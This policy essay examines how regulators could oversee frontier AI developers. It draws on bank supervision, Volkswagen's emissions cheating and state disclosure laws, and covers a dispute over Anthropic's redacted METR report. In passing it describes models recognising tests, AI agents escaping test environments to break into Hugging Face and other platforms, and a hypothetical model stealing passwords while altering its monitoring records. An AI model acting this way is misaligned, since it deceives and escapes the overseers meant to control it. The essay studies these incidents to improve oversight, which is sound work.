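Bank supervisors see more of a company's private information than almost any other regulators. Large American banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors meet everyone from board members to specialists. They can ask how an executive became comfortable with a decision, a question no standard form would include. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banking groups.

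Federal Reserve supervisors also had access to the confidential records of Silicon Valley Bank, which was not one of those eight. After the bank failed on 10 March 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) found in its own review that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and that they had done too little about the weaknesses they did find. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* puts the bank's board and managers first among the causes. They had not fully appreciated the weaknesses either, so supervisors could not rely on them for a full understanding of the risk.

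Officials had plenty of warning about the bank's problems but did not force it to change in time, so secrecy does not explain its failure. The bank's published accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity. It also had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

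The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly blames a policy shift toward lower standards and "a less assertive supervisory approach" after Congress loosened banking rules in 2018 (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*). Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so this was largely a criticism of his predecessors. The finding that the supervisors he oversaw acted too slowly is more convincing, because he had no reason to invent it.

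Silicon Valley Bank's depositors learned about supervisors' concerns too late to act on them. The Federal Reserve released a large amount of confidential supervisory information with its review, as Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* notes, but only after the bank had collapsed. Confidentiality makes banks more willing to share bad news with supervisors, and publishing that news early could start a run. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from knowing whether supervisors are acting on what they learn.

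### Volkswagen and the road test

Carmakers test their own cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of the tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect a test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to turn on the full pollution controls only then. An official who repeated the laboratory test would have got the same false result as the company.

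In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable emissions instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit that hoped to show how clean American diesels were. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed tests in California's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

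The road test caught Volkswagen because it was a different kind of test from the official one, rather than a more careful version of it. Even so, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for over a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator refused to approve its diesels for the next model year. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

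### What carries over to frontier AI

Volkswagen admitted to cheating on emissions tests when it needed a certificate to sell new cars, and drug companies hand over patients' data because they can't sell a new medicine without approval. Bank supervisors didn't have this leverage over Silicon Valley Bank, which was already operating. California's SB 53 doesn't provide it for AI either, because developers need no approval to release a model. The state can fine a developer that breaks the law, but it can't hold up a release until the developer gives a better answer, as the FDA can with a drug.

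A register of tests should transfer easily to AI, since counting tests doesn't require a theory of how models work. Raw data would be less useful than it is for medicines. Two statisticians with the same patients' records will usually agree on whether a drug beat a placebo, because they accept the same rules for a fair trial. AI testers have no agreed rules for elicitation, so they could draw different conclusions from the same transcripts. Nuclear regulators have an agreed measure of the chance of a damaged reactor core, and banks have standard measures of possible losses, but no similar measure exists for the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes.

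AI models also change faster than the things other regulators approve. A drug is the same molecule years after its approval, whereas developers may retrain an internal model every week. The MAX is a closer comparison, because Boeing presented it as a variant of an aircraft certified in 1967. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models, and it still lists its recommendation to update the rule as open. An AI developer that decides for itself whether a change is "material" has the same opportunity to play down the change that Boeing's staff had when they called MCAS an addition to speed trim. A regulator could close this gap by defining what counts as new, or it could require developers to report every change above some size and decide for itself which ones to examine.

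Because few experts work outside the companies, AI regulators may be tempted to delegate as the FAA did. If they do, they would need a rule the FAA lacked, requiring company staff who act for the regulator to report any serious safety concern, even if no required document calls for it. Those staff would also need protection from their employer. Otherwise, they would sign off on more documents for the regulator without telling it much more.

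The Volkswagen case is encouraging for released models, because outsiders can buy access and test them under conditions the developer did not choose. They cannot do this with unreleased models. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software, so someone at the company could eventually confess, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test without anyone having intended it, and its developer may not know. In that case, questioning the company would not reveal the problem, and a heavy fine for lying would not prevent it. The best equivalent of a road test would be to study what the model did in ordinary use, which for an internal model means reading the company's logs.

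### Supervision without a desk

Some people, including Peter Wills in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argue that AI needs something closer to bank supervision than to product approval. Supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and decide for themselves what to investigate. Supervision can be continuous, with information arriving between releases and annual reports, and dedicated, with one team following one company long enough to learn how it works.

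The argument for continuous supervision rests on features that AI shares with banking and nuclear power. A company can prepare for a fixed test or form, as Volkswagen did, but it is harder to prepare for an official who may ask for anything. The companies are also complicated enough that a visitor would spend most of a short inspection finding out where things are. Problems can also start and end between inspections. OpenAI's agents left their first message on the unauthorised board 60 days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. A one-day inspection at a random time each year would have had a 16% chance of falling within those 60 days, and a quarterly one 66%, but the inspector would still have had to open the right log. A supervisor who spoke to several teams every week might well have heard about the board from the team that noticed it in late May.

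Supervising a company does not always require an office inside it. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency posts staff permanently to large banks, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Nuclear inspectors have to be near the reactor's equipment, but most of what an AI supervisor would need is on servers, including models' written reasoning, records of their actions, alerts from monitoring software and versions of a model without refusal training. Close study of a model's weights would need to happen at the company, because a copy in a government building would give thieves a second target. For other work, an official who can search the company's logs from another city would learn more than one who works on site but has no right to search them. Proposals to place officials inside AI companies are therefore incomplete unless they specify what those officials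 may access.

Such supervision is expensive, which is one reason few industries have it. Assigning 20 supervisors to each of five developers would take 100 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, three times the budget of the American centre that tests AI models. That is very little for companies of this size, which could pay it through fees, as banks commonly do for their own supervision. Supervising every developer this way would become unaffordable if dozens of companies reached the frontier. Finding 100 people who can question a frontier developer's engineers might be harder than paying them.

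Supervisors would still depend on the company to sort and summarise most of what they read, and long contact with its staff makes cultural capture more likely. Bank supervisors reduce that risk by rotating staff and by examining one issue at several banks at once. Supervisors of AI developers could do the same, so that a team used to one developer's methods could compare them with those of its rivals.

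Silicon Valley Bank is the hardest case for this approach, since its supervisors had lasting access and found serious problems but still did not act in time. More access would not have fixed that, but a rule that automatically restricted the bank when a finding stayed unresolved for a fixed period might have. Officials would then have needed a reason to let the bank carry on instead of a reason to stop it. Under a similar rule, a frontier developer could be barred from using a new model internally until it had answered the supervisor's question.

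## Can a decision be legitimate if it rests on the regulated company's evidence?

Even a regulator that acts in time may have to rely on what the company has told it. Two invented cases suggest that people can have grounds to complain about such a decision even if it turns out well.

Suppose a developer asks an agency for permission to release a model that some biologists think could help people make a virus more infectious. Two officials read the developer's test results at its offices. They may not take copies, they have no laboratory, and nobody else sees the results. The agency announces that it is satisfied, the model goes on sale, and it never helps anyone do harm. The decision was correct, but the agency gave the biologists no reason to change their minds, and it would have made the same announcement if the results had been misleading.

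Suppose another agency publishes the tests of a similar model, pays two universities to repeat them, and holds a hearing where the developer and its critics question each other. The universities find signs of danger, so the agency delays the release by six months. A year later, better tests show that the model was harmless. The decision was wrong, and it kept a useful product from customers. But the developer could see why it had lost, dispute the evidence and appeal.

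A decision is legitimate here if the body that made it had the right to do so and people have reason to accept it even if they think it is wrong. Legitimacy is different from accuracy, and also from popularity, since people may trust an agency that doesn't deserve it. Accuracy still matters to legitimacy, because if an open procedure usually gave wrong answers, people would soon have no reason to accept its decisions.

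### The argument against relying on developers

The argument that decisions about frontier models lack legitimacy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can assess the reasons for it, or a trustworthy body can assess the reasons for them.
2. Decisions about frontier models rest on evidence from developers, who have an interest in the outcome.
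3. No independent body can check that evidence.
4. Decisions about frontier models therefore lack legitimacy.

The public, like the developer, has a claim to reasons for a regulator's decision, because allowing a release exposes people to a risk that most of them never agreed to.

### Do citizens have to understand the evidence?

The demand for reasons that people can assess comes largely from the philosopher John Rawls. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses his idea of public reason as a standard for AI governance, under which officials have to justify their decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. Rawls applied the idea mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, and he let public arguments draw on uncontroversial science. So citizens don't need to understand virology before their government can regulate viruses. But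 a developer's private test results don't qualify as uncontroversial science, because hardly anyone outside the company has seen them.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects to what she calls blind deference, in which citizens have to go along with a group's decisions without any control over the group or any way to make sure that its reasons are ones they could accept. Voters who leave drug safety to an elected government can vote that government out, but they have no such control over a company's safety team. If a regulator repeats a developer's conclusion without checking it, citizens are deferring blindly to the developer, even though they elected the government that appointed the regulator.

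The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that technical policies can be legitimate even when ordinary citizens can't assess the science behind them, provided citizens can reliably judge what trustworthy scientific experts agree on. She proposes that citizens judge experts by their training, their honesty and whether they answer their critics, and she applies these criteria to global warming. A citizen who knows no physics can find out that climate scientists in many countries, working for rival institutions, agree that people are warming the planet.

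Some claims about AI would pass this test. Researchers at several organisations have found that models can recognise when someone is testing them, so a citizen can check whether experts agree about that. But when a developer makes a claim about its unreleased model, there may be no outside experts to agree or disagree. Anderson's answer therefore supports decisions based on widely studied facts about AI more than decisions based on one company's tests of one model.

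Agreement from more experts does not always strengthen the evidence for a claim. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Agreement from ten thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

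Suppose half of all models are safe, and a developer calls its model safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 30% of the time when it isn't. A citizen who hears the developer call its model safe should put the chance that it is safe at 75%.

| Who else agrees that the model is safe | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| A reviewer who accepts whatever the developer reports | 75% |
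| A reviewer who catches half of the developer's false reassurances | 86% |
| A tester as accurate as the developer, who runs separate tests | 90% |

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it used much of the company's evidence but challenged it, and at least one of Anthropic's answers changed as a result. The reviews probably had an effect like that of the reviewer in the example who catches half the false reassurances. That reviewer provides most of the benefit of separate tests, so a body can assess reasons on the public's behalf without producing all of its own data.

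A risk report also contains a recommendation, which needs a different kind of support. A citizen might believe a developer's estimate that a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster and still think that too high. Anderson's criteria can help the citizen judge the estimate, but skill in testing models gives a company no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise concludes that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of ten gaps it found in Britain's arrangements was that nobody had defined which harms and risks are acceptable.

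### Checking by permission

Developers have a stake in how regulators judge their models, but this alone doesn't make their evidence unusable. Courts can hear from the accused, who has the most at stake in the verdict, because the other side gets to cross-examine them.

Independent bodies can check at least some of developers' evidence. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to warn readers about the cuts and explain how much they affected its findings, and it used that right.

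The UK AI Security Institute has also tested several companies' models, but its access depends on their cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. Rost points out that nobody is required to tell Parliament or the public about such a refusal. A more accurate premise would be that independent bodies can check some of the evidence when the company lets them.

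The need for permission is a problem even if companies usually grant it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life without being subject to the other's control. A kind master still dominates a slave, because he could stop being kind at any time. Similarly, a developer that has admitted every reviewer so far can refuse the next one. Releasing a dangerous model interferes in people's lives. Withholding evidence doesn't do so by itself, but it leaves people with little chance of contesting the release. On Pettit's account, a developer's record of granting access therefore can't substitute for a right to it.

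Access also achieves little if the regulator cannot act on what it learns. The political scientist Mark Bovens holds that a company is accountable to a body only if that body can find out what the company did, make the company justify its conduct, and impose consequences.

| Body | Can it get the information? | Can it make the developer justify itself? | Can it impose consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
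| METR | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Only by publishing criticism |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Yes, including fines |

The argument is therefore stronger against Britain's arrangements than against the EU's. The Commons committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company safety assessments differ. The EU office can in principle meet all of Bovens's conditions, though it may lack the staff to use its powers well.

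### Medicines, burdens of proof and doing nothing

If company evidence made decisions illegitimate, most safety regulation would be illegitimate. Drug companies run their own trials, and manufacturers supply most of the evidence on AI medical devices. Yet Rost rates the FDA's system for approving those devices "adequate" on legitimacy and "strong" on accountability. The EU AI Act lets providers assess most high-risk systems themselves and requires an outside assessor only for biometric identification.

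The FDA also relies on data from the companies it regulates. This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a decision can't be legitimate if the evidence comes from an interested party, but it doesn't answer the complaint that nobody can check the evidence. The FDA can check a drug company's data, so someone can consistently accept its decisions about medicines and reject a decision about an AI model for which officials saw only a summary.

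Another objection is that a regulator doesn't need to check a claim if the law puts the burden of proof on the company. Suppose a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and it offers a private test that officials can't examine. Officials can refuse permission because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe. Any citizen can assess that reason without knowing whether the model is safe, which makes refusals much easier to justify.

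The burden of proof does less to make approvals legitimate. When officials approve a model, they again rely on the developer's evidence, and the public needs some reason to think that evidence was good. A strict burden would also block safe models whose developers could not prove them safe, such as the silent developers in Dye's model who have nothing to show. It can therefore make decisions more legitimate but less accurate.

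Checking a company's reports and penalizing false ones work better together than either does alone, because a penalty deters lying only if the company is likely enough to be caught. Suppose hiding a bad result lets a developer release a model three months early, which is worth $300 million to it, and the fine is $1 billion. The fine deters a purely self-interested company only if the chance of being caught is above 30%. For a widely used model it might be, because customers and researchers could find the same fault. For a model used only inside the company, the chance is probably much lower. Raising the fine to $10 billion would cut the required chance to 3%, but regulators rarely impose fines of that size.

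The most serious objection is that doing nothing also needs a justification. In Britain and the United States, a developer can generally release a model without anyone's approval. If a regulator could act but declined because its evidence came from the company, the company would decide alone, using the same evidence, and the public would have even less say. So the argument can't show that regulators should stay out. At most, it shows that a decision based on unchecked evidence is less legitimate than one based on checked evidence, and such a decision may still be more legitimate than leaving the matter to the developer.

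If legitimacy is a matter of degree, officials who can't check everything before a deadline can still make their decision more legitimate. They could publish a list of the claims they checked and the ones they took on trust. They could also make an approval lapse after six months unless somebody had checked the rest. The biologists in the invented case would still not have seen the file, but they would know which claim to challenge and when they could next do so.

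### Six arrangements on one scale

Rost's study is unusual in comparing AI oversight with what political theory requires of authority in general. Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, whether someone can correct or halt the system, whether decisions are made at the right level of government, and whether the arrangement would survive the failure of one of its parts.

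Rost listed the arrangements in order of how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. The exception is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He included it because people often propose it as a model for AI. He identifies which of his ratings another analyst might reasonably change, and the last column shows how those changes would affect the totals.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Non-domination | Strained or failing, out of 6 | After changing borderline ratings |
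|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Strained | 3 | 3 |
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | 3 | 5 |
| Nuclear inspection (as a model) | Adequate | Strong | Strained | 2 | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Strained | 4 | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | 6 | 5 |

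Rost's ratings of oversight fall as the AI gets more capable, most consistently for legitimacy and non-domination. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is thin. Three borderline ratings are enough to put the EU AI Act level with the voluntary commitments and above the British institute. Rost also acknowledges that the most capable systems happen to have the newest and weakest institutions, so ordering the cases by the age of the institution would fit the ratings about as well.

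Rost devised the framework, chose the cases and made all 36 ratings himself. He asks for independent raters to repeat the exercise, which would probably change some of the ratings. He assessed the EU Act as it stood in early 2026, before the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. He also describes self-reporting as the only form of accountability under the voluntary commitments, which overlooks METR's published reviews of Anthropic.

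Rost's most important claim is that disclosure can't solve some problems. It works well against a trade secret, because a statistician given the formula behind a sentencing tool could assess it. It helps somewhat when an agency has too many products to review, or when a standards body has turned a word like "fairness" into technical specifications. But Rost argues that disclosure fails when a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, since an evaluator with the model's weights and training records might still not know what the model would do after release. He says disclosure also fails when a developer designs, runs and interprets its own oversight.

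Rost is less clear about abilities that nobody can measure directly. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but a test that finds no dangerous ability in a model can't prove that there is none. In his text, Rost groups this problem with those that better arrangements can ease, but in his summary table he writes that disclosure doesn't solve it.

A developer that oversees itself seems a poor example of the limits of disclosure, because the remedy is an outside overseer, and disclosure to that overseer would be useful. A model that recognises tests is a harder problem, but disclosure still helps. Outsiders with the same access as Anthropic to Claude Mythos 5 and its transcripts could have challenged the company's first explanation of the break-in, as its own researchers later did.

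Rost also argues that Hardwig's and Goldman's advice on trusting experts fails for frontier AI, because an AI system has no community of peers to correct it. That may be true of trusting a model's output, but officials who rely on a developer are mostly trusting its staff, who have peers at rival companies, at METR and in public institutes. The reasons for a decision can also be easier to understand than the model. If officials block a model because nobody has shown that it is safe, citizens can assess that reason even if no one understands the model.

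Rost says his pattern would be wrong if a highly capable system turned out to be obscure because of ordinary company secrecy. A dispute in Britain over METR's latest report on Anthropic looks like such a case, although Rost allows that one arrangement can involve several kinds of obscurity at once.

### Parliament asks for the redacted evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Faisal, Byrne asked for either the unredacted report or the missing material in some other form, along with the basis for each redaction. He wanted an answer by 4 December.

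Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She also accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

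Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, the committee had published no answer.

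Citizens could accept Anthropic's reason for keeping the details from rivals. If the missing pages would help other companies build dangerous systems sooner, publishing them could harm the public as well as Anthropic's business. People accept secrecy about weapons on similar grounds, as long as somebody accountable to them can see what is secret. But when Byrne asked for the basis of each redaction, White gave one reason for all of them, so the committee can't tell whether every redaction protects a research method or some only spare the company embarrassment. Anthropic could have labelled each redaction by type without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

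Showing the report to the committee in confidence would still risk a leak, partly because parliamentary privilege protects an MP who reads out a secret in the chamber. If the committee's 11 members and four staff each had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%. If only the chair and one technical adviser read it, the chance would be 2%. A supervised reading room would lower the chance further. Anthropic already took a similar risk when it let METR's staff see the material, so it would be hard to argue that no outside reader is acceptable.

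Most of the committee's members would also need help understanding the pages. An adviser from the AI Security Institute could tell them whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. But the institute relies on Anthropic's goodwill for access to Anthropic's models, so the committee might prefer an academic who does not depend on the company.

How much Parliament needs the missing evidence depends on what it wants to do. METR is independent of Anthropic, had seen the full evidence and had criticised the company before, so its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is a reasonable basis for a law that makes developers report how fast they are improving their models. White's letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a stronger measure, a legal limit on how fast AI improves itself. To set that limit, legislators would need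 to know how METR measured the speed, how uncertain the figure was and what might push it higher. Anthropic is in effect recommending the limit to legislators, but it refuses to show them its best evidence on how fast progress is.

By Bovens's standard, the committee is best placed to make companies justify themselves. It questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 13 October, and its letters have put Anthropic's reasons on the public record. But the committee has much less information than METR, and little power to impose consequences. Commons committees can formally send for papers, but Parliament has little practical means of punishing a company that won't hand them over. The committee can criticise Anthropic and recommend new laws, which would be unlikely to pass without the government's support.

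Members of the US Congress have faced the same difficulty. In the follow-up letter about Anthropic's break-ins published by Rep. Casar's office, they called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". They asked whether it would publish METR's findings on three of the incidents in full, and by what date.

If Anthropic agrees to Byrne's new request, British voters will still have to rely on others to tell them what the missing pages contain. But they would be relying on MPs, whom they can question and vote out, as well as on METR. If the company refuses again, it will need a better reason than commercial sensitivity, because Byrne is no longer asking for anything that its competitors would see.

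## What can compulsory disclosure achieve?

Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to report on their models, so Byrne's committee has to ask them for information. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have such laws, although New York's and Illinois's take effect only in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets out what to send and when.

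### Who must tell what to whom

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one with over $500 million in revenue the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report with each new model, giving its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries about internal use.

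New York rewrote its act in early 2026 to follow California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies many of California's sentences word for word, but some of its changes help officials. New York developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each kind of risk. They also need the state's agreement to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas a Californian developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" and inform the state in writing.

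New York's original bill would have let the Attorney General read developers' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The transparency and reporting sections of the final act do not include this right.

Illinois follows the same pattern but is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate, the auditor can read unredacted documents, but the state receives a redacted audit report.

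| Rule | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
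| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | Every three months, or as agreed | Every three months, or as agreed | No separate summary |
| Can officials read what the public version leaves out? | No right to | No right in the disclosure rules | No right in the Senate version | Yes, apart from national security redactions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

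The source for the Illinois penalties is Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), and the source for the New York ones is a bill summary by BillTrack50. All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What "trust but verify" leaves to trust

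*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, brought the phrase "trust but verify" into California's AI policy. In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues argue that rules written today may not suit next year's models, but that waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, under the law the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies then verify what they disclose.

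Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but want California to strengthen it. They think the state needs more capable outside evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They leave some large questions to the officials who carry out the law, including how detailed a safety framework should be and which incident reports to handle first.

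SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company, demand test data or insist on an answer to a follow-up question. Officials can compare a report with earlier ones, with tips from employees and with whatever outsiders have discovered. The Attorney General can obtain documents by suing, but needs some reason to suspect a violation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk would take verified compliance.

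SB 53 does make those intentions binding, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) presents mandated transparency as the right starting point, since AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But fining companies for broken promises also gives them a reason to promise less. It is much easier to prove that a company broke a commitment to test for biological risks every three months than a commitment to test "regularly". New York's demand for detail should help. In California, a developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

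### One incident, four authorities

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer's engineers find that a model they use for programming has been collecting passwords to other systems. To hide this, it has altered the records that its monitoring software reads. Nobody has been hurt. Within a day, managers decide that this is a critical safety incident under the state laws, because the model deceived its developer outside a test and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

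| Authority | After 3 days | After 15 days | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Perhaps nothing | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short statement, and whether it involved internal use | Also a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use |
| New York | What California learns by day 15 | The same, plus any corrections the developer chooses to send | Also a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use |
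| Illinois | What New York learns | The same, plus any corrections the developer chooses to send | Also a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use |
| EU | Probably nothing | A first report, if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the rules cover the model | Also about three updates, if the incident is still unresolved |

So New York and Illinois could know about the incident 12 days before California. That could matter if the model is still running and an official can persuade the company to stop it. After that, the states learn little more, because all three laws require only a "short and plain statement" of what happened, which might be a single paragraph. By June, all three states might still not have seen the model's reasoning, the altered records or the list of passwords. The EU AI Office can demand more information, if the AI Act covers a model used only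 internally.

If the managers decide that the model did not "materially" increase the risk of a catastrophe, they have no duty to report the incident to any of the three states. It might appear in a quarterly summary, but only if the developer has assessed the risk and thinks the incident worth mentioning. Officials can't dispute the managers' reading of "materially", because they don't know that anything happened.

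The deadlines also depend on when a company learns of an incident. California's 15 days run from the developer "discovering" the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so managers can't gain time by putting off a decision. But it isn't clear whose knowledge counts. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a warning at OpenAI stayed with one team. If a single team's knowledge is enough, companies have a strong reason to make sure warnings reach the people who file the reports.

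### The first year of SB 53

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first prominent test of California's AI safety law. The state concluded that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The statute makes this conclusion easy to understand. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

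- someone gains access to a model's weights or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Agents using an unauthorised message board were arguably deceiving OpenAI, but the state would also have had to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

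In this case a duty to report would have added little, since OpenAI announced its part the day after it made the connection. The duty would matter more for a company that preferred to stay quiet. Requiring reports only after an injury also delays learning. If one in 200 escapes from a test environment injured someone, there would be a 61% chance that 100 escapes would injure nobody and so lead to no report under the injury rules.

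Governor Gavin Newsom has in effect accepted that the law covers too little. In September he ordered agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024 (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked outside platforms. It proposes wider incident reporting and safety standards set by the state instead of companies. These are still proposals, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that new California laws usually take effect only the following January.

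The public can't yet judge how companies have used the reporting system. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, and California's first annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymous totals. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A low total would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models were safe, that companies interpreted "materially" narrowly, or that they had not searched their logs.

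### Trade secrets and short summaries

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years, and must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting. This is close to the explanation Byrne wanted from Anthropic. But the developer decides which redactions are "necessary", and a trade secret can be almost anything that is valuable because competitors don't know it. A model's score on a hacking test could qualify, since it would show rivals how far ahead the company is.

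American constitutional law also limits what a state can publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's test data could be property, so the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep secret. The Court held that it owed none for data Monsanto had submitted after the law made clear that officials could disclose it. But Monsanto got permission to sell its pesticides in return for that data, and SB 53 offers developers no licence. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. A state that tried to publish developers' detailed test results could face a similar challenge.

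These cases concern publication, and they don't prevent officials from reading trade secrets in confidence, as the FDA does with drug companies' data. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General see unredacted audit reports on request, according to LegiPlex. The weakness of the state laws here is therefore mostly a political choice. SB 53 keeps internal-use summaries confidential, which removes the main reason for leaving things out of them, but it doesn't require developers to send the underlying test data.

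The laws also don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. Anthropic could correct its first account of the Mythos 5 break-in because it still had the transcript and could restart the model from a chosen point. A developer that had deleted the transcript or that version of the model could have met all its reporting duties, but nobody could have tested its explanation. A law could require developers to keep the logs and the exact version of the model, which would take up some storage space but reveal nothing to rivals.

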